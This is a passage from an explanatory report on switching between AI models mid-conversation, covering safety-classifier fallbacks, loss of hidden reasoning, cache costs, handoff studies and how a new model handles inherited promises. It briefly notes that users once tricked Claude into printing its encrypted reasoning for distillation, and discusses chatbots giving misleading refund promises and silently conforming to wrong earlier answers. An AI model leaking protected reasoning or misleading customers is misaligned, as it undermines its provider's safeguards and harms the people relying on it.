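If the same app waited for complete replies instead of streaming them, the API would leave Fable's two paragraphs out of turn 3, and Opus 4.8 would answer from the beginning without seeing them. The `fallback` block would come first in the content, as if the classifier had blocked Fable before it wrote anything. Only the usage record would show that Fable had produced some output, which the developer would still pay for.

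Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that a streaming app has already shown the partial text to the user. The drawback is that Opus has to continue an answer that Fable started. If Fable introduced three steps but wrote only one, Opus has to infer the other two. Without streaming, one model writes the whole answer. Anyone testing handoffs should record whether the replies were streamed, because streaming affects what the second model receives.

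Anthropic has changed how it marks early fallbacks in a stream. According to Bricken and colleagues' guide of June 9, 2026, when a response was blocked before any output, the stream began with the fallback model's answer and no event marked the switch. In Anthropic's current documentation, from November 2026, the stream begins with a `fallback` block in this case. Software that follows the June guide's advice to check the usage record works with both versions.

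### Unfinished tool calls

A classifier can also stop a model while it is writing a tool call. This leaves half a command, which other software can't run. Anthropic tells developers what to do with everything that came before the `fallback` block when they send the conversation back for the next turn:

- They keep the visible text.
- They keep calls to tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search, if the result arrived, and drop the rest.
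- They drop calls to tools that the developer's own software runs.
- They drop the hidden reasoning.

The `fallback` block itself has to stay where it was, because the API uses its position to check the hidden reasoning around it.

Dropping calls to the developer's own tools is risky if the app runs each one as soon as it arrives in the stream. The app might run a call from Fable that deletes a file, then send Opus a transcript without that call. A safer design would wait until the reply is complete before running any calls.

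When Opus takes over in the middle of a streamed answer, the API gives it only the text that Fable had written in that answer. If Fable had completed a web search during turn 3, Opus would finish the answer without seeing the search results, except for anything Fable had already mentioned. The app sends the results back with the rest of the transcript in turn 4, so Opus would see them too late to use them in its turn 3 answer.

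### Which models can read the hidden reasoning

Anthropic returns a model's hidden reasoning in "thinking blocks". According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers can see at most a summary written by a different model, but the block also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. The application sends the block back with the next request, and the API decrypts the reasoning and adds it to the model's input.

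When a conversation switches models on the Claude API, the API passes the old model's reasoning to the new model only if the new model is allowed to read it. Otherwise, the API leaves the reasoning out of that request, without an error or a charge. The table shows what happens to the reasoning from earlier turns when a conversation moves between Anthropic's newer models.

| Moving from | To Haiku 5.5 | To Sonnet 5.5 | To Opus 5.5 | To Fable 5.1 | To Fable 5.2 |
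|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Same model | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Lost | Same model | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Opus 5.5 | Lost | Lost | Same model | Kept | Kept |
| Fable 5.1 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Same model | Kept |
| Fable 5.2 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Same model |

Reasoning usually passes from less capable models to more capable ones, but not the reverse. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, can read the reasoning of every other model in the table, but none of them can read its reasoning. Fable 5.1 is an exception because it can't read the reasoning of the smaller Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

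According to Anthropic, no model permitted as a safety fallback can read the reasoning of the model that refused. In the code-review example, Opus 4.8 would receive Fable 5.1's conclusions about the login page from turns 1 and 2, but only as much of the reasoning behind them as Fable included in its visible answers.

The loss is usually temporary. The encrypted blocks stay in the application's copy of the conversation, so if the user switches back, Fable 5.1 can again read its reasoning from turns 1 and 2. It can also read Opus 4.8's reasoning from the turns in between. But Fable's reasoning from the interrupted part of turn 3 is gone if the developer dropped it, as Anthropic instructs.

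Returning to the old model can also go wrong if the application has changed the conversation. For its newest models, Anthropic checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are unchanged since the model produced the reasoning. If they aren't, the API either rejects the request or drops the reasoning. A developer who rewrites the system prompt to suit the fallback model should therefore restore the original before switching back.

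These limits are a matter of policy, since Anthropic's API does pass reasoning to a different model when a conversation moves to a more capable one. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the developer guide, explains the limits. People had been able to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation, and they could then use that text to train competing models. Anthropic restricts passing reasoning to less capable models because their safeguards are weaker. That makes sense, but someone whose harmless request triggers a classifier gets a weaker model that also has less information about the work so far.

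### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's rule is similar. Its API can reuse hidden reasoning within a model family, such as GPT-5.6, but removes it when a conversation moves to another family or to a less capable model in the same family. OpenAI also says the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, can reuse each other's reasoning, which seems to conflict with the rule about less capable models. The rule is more specific, so developers should probably expect to lose the reasoning when they switch to a less capable model. Like Anthropic, OpenAI says one reason for the rule is to prevent distillation.

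Both companies' APIs list what they removed in a field called `input_transformations`. When OpenAI removes reasoning because of a model switch, it lists the reason as `model_mismatch`. The request still succeeds, so a developer who never checks the field may not notice the removal.

OpenAI's API used to reject some handoffs outright. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Using previous_response_id fails when swapping from reasoning -> non-reasoning models*, a developer reported getting an error when switching models. According to the error message, only the model that had produced the reasoning could receive it. An error stops the conversation, but the developer finds out about the problem immediately.

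Hidden reasoning can also fail to transfer when the model stays the same. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a failure at LiteLLM, a company that makes gateway software. Some customers were spreading requests to OpenAI models over several accounts. OpenAI had tied the encrypted reasoning to the account that produced it, so follow-up requests failed whenever the gateway sent them to a different account. LiteLLM fixed this by having the gateway check which account had produced the reasoning and send the follow-up there.

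Google has published less about what happens to the old model's reasoning after a switch. Its *Gemini thinking* tells developers to keep sending it and says that "the backend manages compatibility." It doesn't list which Gemini models can read reasoning from which others, so developers can't tell in advance what the new model will be able to use.

Google's older API has a stricter rule for tool calls. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models reject a request if a tool call from the current turn arrives without its encrypted reasoning. A call made by another company's model lacks this reasoning, so it fails the check. Google discourages adding tool calls from elsewhere, but provides placeholder text that turns off the check when a developer has no alternative. Gemini then receives the call and its result without the reasoning behind the call.

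A handoff between turns may lose little with older models, because they don't use reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 leave it out by default, as do Anthropic's Haiku models up to 4.5, Opus models before 4.5 and Sonnet models before 4.6. A switch during a turn may lose more, because these models use their reasoning while they work through a series of tool calls.

### What the new model may misunderstand

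A model that can't see the reasoning behind an earlier decision may reopen the decision or misread it. Suppose that in turn 1 of the code review, Fable 5.1 considered fixing the login page with a standard security library but rejected it because it would break the company's old mobile app. It told the user only that it would write the check by hand. Opus 4.8 might now recommend the library, or it might guess that the company doesn't allow outside libraries and avoid them for the rest of the project.

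This is inferred from what the new model receives and has not been measured. The providers' statements offer some support, though neither company gives figures. Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning can significantly increase the number of tokens a model writes, which suggests that the model has to work things out again. Google warns that performance may degrade if developers leave out the encrypted reasoning attached to ordinary text.

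The closest real case is the Claude Code bug of March 2026, in which a model lost its earlier reasoning even though there was no handoff. But the bug overlapped with two other changes that affected quality, so the users' complaints can't show how much harm the missing reasoning did.

The new model receives anything the old model explained in its visible answer. If Fable had mentioned the mobile app in turn 1, Opus would have received that information. Anthropic blocks requests to reproduce hidden reasoning in the answer, but it allows developers to ask for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result. Such explanations make replies longer, but they are probably the simplest protection against this kind of misunderstanding.

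### The cost of starting a new cache

The new model can't use the old model's prompt cache, which stores the results of calculations already done on the earlier text, because those results depend on the old model's weights. Providers keep this cache to save money on long conversations, since the model then only has to process what is new on each turn. Anthropic notes that switching models in Claude Code means recomputing the whole request, even when the text is identical.

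Anthropic normally charges 10% of the standard input price to read text from the cache. Writing text to the cache costs 125% of the standard input price if the cache lasts five minutes, or 200% if it lasts an hour. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the input price as $10 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 and $5 for Opus 5.

If a 100,000-token conversation is already in Fable 5.1's cache, reading it for one more turn costs 10 cents. Switching to Opus 5 means writing the same text to a new five-minute cache, which costs 62.5 cents even though Opus 5 is half the price. Each later turn costs 5 cents to read instead of 10, so it takes about 11 more turns to recover the extra cost on the old text alone. Output also costs half as much on Opus 5, so long answers would reduce the number of turns needed.

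Anthropic removes most of this cost when a classifier causes the switch. It bills the old text as if it had already been in the fallback model's cache, so the charge in this example would be 5 cents instead of 62.5. Developers get this discount automatically if they use Anthropic's built-in fallback. If they write their own, they get it by sending back the token from the refusal. The discount doesn't cover refusals by Haiku 5.5 or switches the user or developer chose.

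Companies that run routers have started to take the cache into account. DigitalOcean's *Release Note* of August 2026 describes a router that tries to reuse caches and lets developers control how much it spends on switching models. But staying with one model isn't always cheaper. LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* reports from the company's own tests that its router can switch between models and still benefit from caching, and that keeping a conversation on one model gives up the savings from sending easier turns to cheaper ones. LiteLLM therefore leaves the single-model option off by default, and recommends it when a switch would change behavior that the application depends on, as in a long coding session.

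## How much does behavior change when one model continues another's conversation?

In short tests, a model that takes over another's conversation usually does about as well as if it had handled the whole conversation itself. Clear differences are more often gains than losses, mostly because weak models benefit from a stronger model's earlier answers. The effects are larger in long coding tasks, where strong models do noticeably worse after taking over from weaker ones. Almost nobody has measured how a handoff affects refusals, tone or promises.

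### Every handoff between nine models

In March 2026, Khraishi and colleagues at the bank NatWest and University College London ran the broadest test so far. They tried all 72 possible handoffs between two of nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The prefix model wrote all of the assistant's turns except the last, and the suffix model wrote the last one. In nine control runs, one for each model, the same model wrote every turn.

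They ran each combination on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage. Only the tenth answer counts, and its score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely its words match a reference answer. In Multi-IF, over three turns, the user adds instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The conversation passes only if it satisfies all of them.

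The switch effect compares the suffix model with itself. If s(A→B) is the score of a conversation that model A starts and model B finishes, then:

Δ(A→B) = average over all conversations of [s(A→B) − s(B→B)]

The switch effect is the difference between two scores on the same conversations, so a hard passage lowers both scores and its effect mostly cancels out. For example, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 77.4 on CoQA when it had written all ten answers, and 73.0 when GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, had written the first nine. The switch effect is 73.0 − 77.4, a loss of about 4.4 points.

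The table shows the largest loss and the largest gain on each benchmark, each followed by the same handoff in reverse. The effects come from unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.1 from what the other columns give.

| Benchmark | Handoff | Suffix model alone | After the handoff | Switch effect | Significant at 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | GPT-5-nano → DeepSeek-v3.2 | 77.4 | 73.0 | −4.5 | Yes |
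| CoQA | DeepSeek-v3.2 → GPT-5-nano | 68.9 | 69.5 | +0.6 | No |
| CoQA | Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-5-nano | 68.9 | 73.1 | +4.2 | Yes |
| CoQA | GPT-5-nano → Gemini 3 Flash | 78.6 | 76.5 | −2.1 | Yes |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5-nano → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.9 | 35.4 | −7.6 | Yes |
| Multi-IF | Claude Haiku 4.5 → GPT-5-nano | 33.3 | 42.9 | +9.6 | Yes |
| Multi-IF | Claude Sonnet 4.5 → GPT-5-nano | 33.3 | 46.5 | +13.1 | Yes |
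| Multi-IF | GPT-5-nano → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.5 | 42.9 | −3.5 | No |

The direction clearly matters. It also matters which models are involved, since GPT-5-nano appears in every row.

Most handoffs made no detectable difference. The effect was significant in 16 of 72 handoffs on CoQA and 18 of 72 on Multi-IF. If handoffs had no effect, about 3.6 of 72 would still be significant at the 95% level by chance, so chance doesn't explain most of these results. But the tests aren't independent, because all eight handoffs to a given model are compared with the same control run. If that run went badly, all eight would look like gains. GPT-5-nano gained in all eight of its Multi-IF handoffs, by 10 points on average. One bad control run probably can't explain a gain that large, but it could explain some of the smaller patterns.

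Of the 34 significant effects, 25 were gains. CoQA had 9 gains and 7 losses, while Multi-IF had 16 gains and 2 losses. Thirteen of the Multi-IF gains went to GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were among the three weakest models on that benchmark. Averaged over all 72 handoffs, the switch effect was +0.4 points on CoQA and +2.0 on Multi-IF. These results suggest that models don't generally do worse when they continue another model's text.

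Even when the switch effect is positive, the user can get a worse answer than the old model would have given. On CoQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 78.4 alone, GPT-5-nano scores 68.9 alone, and GPT-5-nano scores 69.9 when it takes over from Sonnet. The switch effect is a gain of 1 point, but the last answer scores 8.5 points lower than if Sonnet had stayed. The difference in ability between the two models matters far more here than the inherited text.

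### Prefix influence and suffix susceptibility

Khraishi and colleagues could predict most of the switch effects from two numbers per model. Prefix influence is how much a model's text helps or hurts whichever model comes next. Suffix susceptibility is how much a model gains or loses from continuing other models' text in general. They fitted this formula:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε(A,B)

Here μ is the average effect over all 72 handoffs, α(A) is the prefix influence of the first model, β(B) is the suffix susceptibility of the second, and ε(A,B) is the effect specific to the pair. For the handoff from GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek-v3.2 on CoQA, μ is +0.4 points, GPT-5-nano's influence is about −1.4 and DeepSeek's susceptibility is about −2.4. Together these predict a loss of about 3.3 points. The measured loss was 4.5, so about 1 point is specific to this pair.

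When used to predict the effect of each handoff from the others, the formula explained 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. A company could use it to avoid a lot of testing, since the number of possible handoffs grows much faster than the number of models. But the shared control runs make the formula look somewhat more accurate than it is. If a model's control run scores unusually high or low by chance, the measured effect of every handoff to that model shifts by the same amount, and the formula counts this shift as susceptibility.

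Prefix influence was more consistent across the two benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.6) than suffix susceptibility (about 0.2). Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored higher on CoQA when it continued any other model's conversation, but on Multi-IF it scored lower after five of the eight models. A company that wants to know how well a model continues another model's conversations probably has to test it on the kind of conversations the company handles.

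### Problems with the Multi-IF results

The largest effects come from Multi-IF, where the score partly reflects the prefix model's performance. To pass, a conversation has to satisfy instructions from all three turns, and the prefix model has met or missed the early ones before the handoff. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes two turns and GPT-5-nano writes the third, 46.5% of conversations pass, the same share as when Sonnet writes all three. At least some of GPT-5-nano's 13-point gain may therefore come from Sonnet's turns.

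This can't be the whole explanation, because a weak start doesn't always lower the score. After two turns by GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash still passed 49.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% when it wrote every turn itself.

Khraishi and colleagues also suggest that models from the same family hand over more smoothly because they share conventions, but a switch within a family doesn't always have a small effect. On CoQA, the six switches among the three GPT-5 models changed the score by at most 1.3 points, and none of the changes was significant. On Multi-IF, the same switches changed the score by between −4.5 and +10.6 points. Three of those changes were significant, all of them gains for a smaller model that took over from a larger one.

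The test was also mild. The suffix model wrote only one turn, with reasoning set to low where possible, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Handoffs in long coding tasks

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix one bug, so a model that takes over partway can inherit a long record of another model's work. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, tested such handoffs in *The Handoff Tax*. They used 500 real software problems and a cheap and a strong model from each of two families: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. They switched models at seven points and counted only the tasks still unfinished at the switch.

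In the table, the last column shows what happened when the new model got the edited files but no record of the earlier steps.

| Handoff | First model alone | Second model alone | After a handoff with full history | After a handoff with files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Luna → Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
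| Sol → Luna | 85.8% | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

By the same definition of the switch effect, the strong models lost 10 and 16 points, and the weak ones gained 11 and 17. These averages over hundreds of tasks are far larger than almost all the effects on CoQA.

The last column helps explain these results. Deleting the history made the strong models better and the weak models worse, so the text affects performance separately from the state of the files. A weak model's record seems to mislead a strong model, while a strong model's record helps guide a weak one. The strong models still fell short of their usual level without the history, which suggests that the weak model's edits also did some harm.

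With the Claude pair, letting Haiku start, discarding its work and beginning again with Opus solved 79.2% of tasks at an average cost of $0.90 per task. Letting Opus continue Haiku's work solved fewer tasks (69.2%) and cost more ($1.61). If these results hold for other models, people who switch to a better model because the current one is stuck would probably do better to start a new session. With the GPT pair, starting again also solved more tasks, but it cost more than continuing ($0.51 against $0.36).

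Ganz and colleagues also added a message, just before Opus took over, saying that a different model had done the earlier work. The pass rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, but most of the loss remained. The increase may be noise, since similar comparisons in the study have a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) found that keeping the history helped, which seems to conflict with the finding that deleting it can help. The researchers interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points across 75 coding tasks and had the same model, Gemma or Devstral take over. All three did better with the full log of the earlier work than with the files alone. The solve rate rose by 6 to 15 points, and the median number of steps fell by more than half. Either of two differences could explain the disagreement. All three are open models of roughly similar size, so none was taking over from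 a much weaker one. The instructions also presented the log as evidence to check, whereas Ganz and colleagues' models received the history as their own past turns.

When Qwen took over from Qwen, having the log cut the number of steps by 59%, about as much as when Gemma or Devstral took over. Much of the extra work that seems to come from switching models may therefore come from losing the log, whichever model continues.

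A strong start doesn't help a weak model on every task. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, gave small open models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning on math problems they could hardly ever solve alone. On the problems that were this hard for all the small models, none solved more than 9.2% even with that help. A coding agent can inherit a half-finished repair, but a weak model continuing a math solution still has to work out the remaining steps itself.

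Li and Goyal also tested whether models could recover from misleading reasoning by interrupting a model's work with its own reasoning about an unrelated question. This test used no text from another model. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of 15 models on ordinary math tests, recovered only 33% of the time on problems that every model could normally solve. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98% of the time, so a high benchmark score does not show that a model will recover well from misleading reasoning.

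### How earlier answers steer later ones

Models also go wrong over long conversations without a switch, which makes handoff effects harder to interpret. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on the wrong answer.

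That study did not switch models, but Ganz and colleagues did, using 535 split-up tasks of the same kind. When Opus 4.7 took over from Haiku 4.5, the result recovered 86% of the difference between the two models, but when Haiku took over from Opus, it kept only 31%. In coding, the two directions came out about equal for this pair. The directions probably differ in the split-up tasks because the last piece of the instruction arrives after the switch, so only the second model sees the whole task. Whether a late switch to a stronger model is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of the problem is still to come.

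Real conversations show the same reliance on earlier answers. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write new replies in 150 logged ChatGPT conversations. Another model classified about 14% of the new replies as distorted by an earlier answer. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first method, which introduced a bug.

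The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the 96 most typical faulty replies. All 96 faults disappeared. Some would have disappeared in any second attempt, but surely not all, so the content of the earlier answers caused the faults, not merely the length of the conversation. In one case GPT-5.2 apologized for the unrelated text as though it had written it.

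The earlier answers in these runs came from the logs, not from GPT-5.2, so the runs were in effect handoffs, even though the paper is about models' "own words". Huang and colleagues didn't set out to measure the effect of switching models, but when they gave models their own earlier answers instead, leaving those answers out also often made little difference to quality. Models may over-rely on whatever appears in the assistant's turns, regardless of who wrote it.

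Some research finds that long conversations do not keep getting worse. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far three open models moved away from GPT-4.1's behavior over eight to ten turns, again without a switch of models. The distance leveled off, and reminding the models of the user's goal usually reduced it. Changing the subject can also hurt performance. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) found that many task switches within a conversation made the same model perform worse. A tester who sees a drop after a handoff therefore has to rule out conversation length and a new topic as causes, which the paired comparison with a control run does.

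### Whether the new model treats the old answers as its own

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied how models respond to assistant turns that someone else has inserted. They collected harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model would pick indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. Then they inserted an earlier turn in which the assistant had chosen the other option, and asked the model for a final answer.

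In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but, when asked, still identified the inserted answer as its own. A user would see the chatbot change its mind for no apparent reason. Models were more likely to recognize that a turn wasn't theirs when its style was unfamiliar, and more likely to abandon the inserted answer when it conflicted with their own preference. If the same happens in real handoffs, a stated opinion is most likely to change when the two models disagree, even if their styles are similar.

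Models rarely mention foreign turns unprompted. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked 14 models only to continue altered conversations, and just two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ever remarked on the foreign turns. Whether a model should correct such turns is a different question.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how certain models were about the next token by how widely they spread their probabilities over the possible tokens. Each of five open models was more certain when continuing its own text than when continuing text by any of the other four. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Less certainty should make replies more varied. A conversation may therefore become less predictable after a handoff even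 if its average quality stays the same, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Refusals, tone and promises

The only figures on harmful requests after a handoff come from *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), in which a tiny model on the user's device starts each reply and a large model in the cloud finishes it. Of 80 requests that a model should not answer directly, the tiny model refused 31. The large model turned 33 of the other 49 into harmless replies but failed to do so for the remaining 16. There was no control run in which the large model answered alone, so it is unclear whether the tiny model's opening words made those 16 failures more likely. Also, safety fallbacks in products such as Claude usually switch from a stronger model to a weaker one, unlike the handoff in this experiment.

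The other evidence comes from comparing models that each handled a whole conversation alone. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), refusal behavior differed more between model families than within a family, even across several generations. Switching providers is therefore more likely to change what a chatbot refuses than switching between one provider's models. Refusals can also change without a switch. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models playing an assigned character refused more unsafe requests as the conversation went on.

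Tone follows a similar pattern. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examines 60 models in scenes where a user pushes back. Habits such as naming the user's feeling, giving a warning or offering an alternative depended largely on which company made the model. Versions of one model line can also differ. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots with simulated users who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down suggestions to seek outside help. The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending outside help, and in OpenAI's lines this changed a lot between older and newer versions.

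These comparisons show that a handoff could change a chatbot's refusals or manner, but not by how much, because the new model also reads the old model's turns and may imitate them. A brisk model that takes over from a warm one might become warmer, or the tone might change abruptly. Many careful refusals earlier in the conversation might make the new model more cautious than usual, and frequent compliance might make it less cautious.

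There seem to be no published measurements of the following:

- how often a model refuses a borderline request after another model's turns, compared with after its own;
- whether a new model keeps a promise that the old one made;
- how much of the old model's tone survives a handoff, and whether users notice the change;
- how much harm comes from losing the old model's hidden reasoning, as distinct from changing the model;
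- what happens with the particular fallbacks that companies use, such as Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8.

Repeated switching has been studied almost as little. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026), two Qwen3 models took turns in CoQA conversations of about 15 turns, and accuracy fell by about a third of a point per turn in one direction. The models also passed each other an approximate copy of their internal calculations to save time, so the copying may have caused the drop. Ordinary routers, which pass on only text, have not been tested over a long conversation.

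## How should a model treat earlier answers that it did not write or now rejects?

A model that takes over a conversation may disagree with an earlier answer. If it has good evidence that the answer was wrong, it should say so and give the right one. Promises are harder to handle, because the user may have acted on them and the company behind the assistant may have to honor them. Blaming the old model rarely helps the user, and the new model often can't know which model wrote the answer.

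### Five responses to a mistaken promise

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant about returning a pair of headphones. In turn 2, the assistant promises a full refund of $180, even though the customer has opened the box. The customer mails the headphones back after turn 3 and orders a different pair after turn 4. In turn 5, the customer asks when the money will arrive. A different model now answers, checks the shop's returns policy and finds that opened headphones don't qualify for a refund.

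The new model could respond in five ways.

| Response | What it might write | Accuracy | Honesty | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conform silently | "Your refund should arrive within a week." | Conflicts with the policy | Dishonest, since the model has read the policy | Wait for money that may never come |
| Contradict silently | "We don't refund opened headphones." | Right about the policy | Misleading, since it ignores the promise | Object, if they remember turn 2 |
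| Correct openly as its own error | "I promised you a refund, but I was wrong. Our policy excludes opened headphones." | Right about the policy and the promise | Honest, except perhaps for the word "I" | Complain or ask for an exception |
| Attribute the turn to another model | "A different model promised you that, and it was wrong." | Right only if a different model wrote it | Honest only if the model knows that | Complain, though it is less clear to whom |
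| Stop and ask | "We promised you a refund that our policy excludes. I'm asking a colleague what we can do." | Right about the policy and the promise | Honest, if a colleague really gets the question | Wait for a decision |

Silently going along with the earlier answer is the worst response here, but it could easily happen. Khraishi and colleagues found that models sometimes stay consistent with inherited answers even when they could check them. Going along with the answer here would also make the problem worse, because the customer would have a second promise to rely on.

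Silent contradiction can mislead the customer, though it looks safer because it states the policy correctly. The customer asked about their own refund, and the policy may not settle that, because the shop might choose to honor the promise or a court might make it pay. The customer may take "We don't refund opened headphones" to mean that they have no claim when they might have one. They may also wonder whether they misread turn 2.

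If the model openly corrects the earlier answer, the customer learns about both the promise and the rule that conflicts with it. They can then show the exchange to an employee and ask for an exception. But an apology alone doesn't get them their money or their headphones back.

Telling the customer that a different model made the promise gives them little they can use, because they were dealing with the shop and chose neither model. It could alert them that other answers from the same model might be wrong too, but it could also sound as if nobody were responsible.

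Stopping to ask works only if the model asks someone who can settle the question. A customer can't decide whether the shop will keep its promise, so the model has to ask an employee. In a coding session, the user can usually answer, since they know what they want. Asking also takes time. A shop with no staff on duty shouldn't let its assistant offer to consult a colleague, because the assistant would have no one to ask.

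The best reply in the refund case openly corrects the earlier answer and refers the matter to staff. The assistant would say that the shop promised a refund in turn 2, that the shop's policy excludes opened headphones, and that the assistant has asked an employee to decide because the customer has already mailed them back. It shouldn't tell the customer that they have no claim, because it doesn't know that.

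### Facts, promises and completed actions

Factual mistakes are the simplest to handle. If the assistant said in turn 2 that the headphones had a two-year warranty and the product page says one year, the new model should give the right figure and mention that it differs from the earlier one. Otherwise the customer may still believe the first figure, or not know which figure to trust.

Early answers are especially likely to need correcting, because models often answer too soon. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), models received the facts of a medical case one piece at a time. More than 55% of the answers came in the first two turns, before the models had enough information, and some models offered a diagnosis after seeing only the question. When the researchers held the question back until the end, accuracy recovered almost to the level models reached when given the whole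 case in a single prompt. A model that takes over in turn 5 therefore shouldn't give much weight to a diagnosis from turn 1 just because it is already in the transcript.

But the new model may be wrong. Safety fallbacks usually pass a conversation to a weaker model, which often can't read the stronger model's hidden reasoning. If Opus 4.8 disagrees with something Fable 5.1 concluded earlier, Fable may well have been right. Before correcting an earlier answer, the new model should check it against something other than its own opinion, such as the returns policy, the original document or the result of running the code. If it has nothing to check against, it can give both answers and explain why they differ.

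The new model also doesn't need to report every disagreement. If it would have recommended a slightly different word or another equally good recipe, mentioning this would only distract the user. It should interrupt to correct a mistake when the mistake could change what the user does.

Promises differ according to who has to keep them. A coding assistant's promise to ask before deleting files concerns its own conduct, so the new model can keep it by asking. The user may have stopped watching closely because of that promise, which is a good reason to keep it even if the new model thinks asking is unnecessary. A promised refund is different because only the shop can pay it, so the new model can't fulfil the promise itself or cancel it because it disagrees.

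Such a promise can cost a company money, as it did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the airline's website to book a flight after a grandmother's death. The site's chatbot said that people who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

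Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Rivers also found that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less trustworthy than another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

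The case didn't involve two models, and Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used. But if an airline can't treat its chatbot as a separate party, a shop would probably struggle to treat one of the two models behind its chatbot that way. The customer has even less reason to distrust turn 2 than Moffatt had to distrust the chatbot, because both of the shop's answers come under the same assistant's name.

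Even so, the decision is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never submitted them, so a company that submits clear terms might do better.

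Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which means that the company carelessly gave out wrong information and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He did not rule that a chatbot's promise is binding as such. By his reasoning, what the shop owes depends on what its customer did because of turn 2. The customer has lost a $180 product if the shop keeps the headphones and pays nothing, but may have lost only the postage and the cost of an unneeded second pair if the shop sends them back.

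This gives the shop a reason to correct mistakes quickly. If a model had found the policy in turn 3, before the customer went to the post office, an open correction could have prevented the whole loss. By turn 5, a correction can only prevent further losses, such as the customer spending the $180 they expect to receive.

Completed actions need the most care. Suppose the assistant promised the refund in turn 2 and also called a payment tool to send the money. The new model should first check whether the payment went through, because the transcript may be incomplete. Under Anthropic's rules for interrupted answers, for example, a developer may have to drop a tool call from the transcript even though the software has already run it. If the money has been sent, the model should report the conflict with the policy and let an employee decide what to do. Taking the money back on its own would be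 a second unauthorized action, and the customer may already have spent it.

### Whether the model can know who wrote an answer

A model needs to know who wrote an earlier turn before it can accept or assign blame for it. The transcript usually doesn't show this, because it labels every earlier reply as the assistant's. Some apps show the user which model wrote each answer, but this helps the model only if the app also includes those names in the model's input.

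Models can sometimes tell from the style of a text that they did not write it. But Wang and colleagues found that models can also mistake an inserted answer for their own, and that they rarely mention turns they did not write unless asked. A model could therefore easily apologize for a promise it never made, as GPT-5.2 apologized for unrelated text in Huang and colleagues' study, or fail to notice that another model made the promise.

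The difference in certainty that G. and Lindsey measured suggests that a model contains more information about authorship than its answers reveal, and a model might one day learn to use it. For now, a model's statement that it did or didn't write something is weak evidence.

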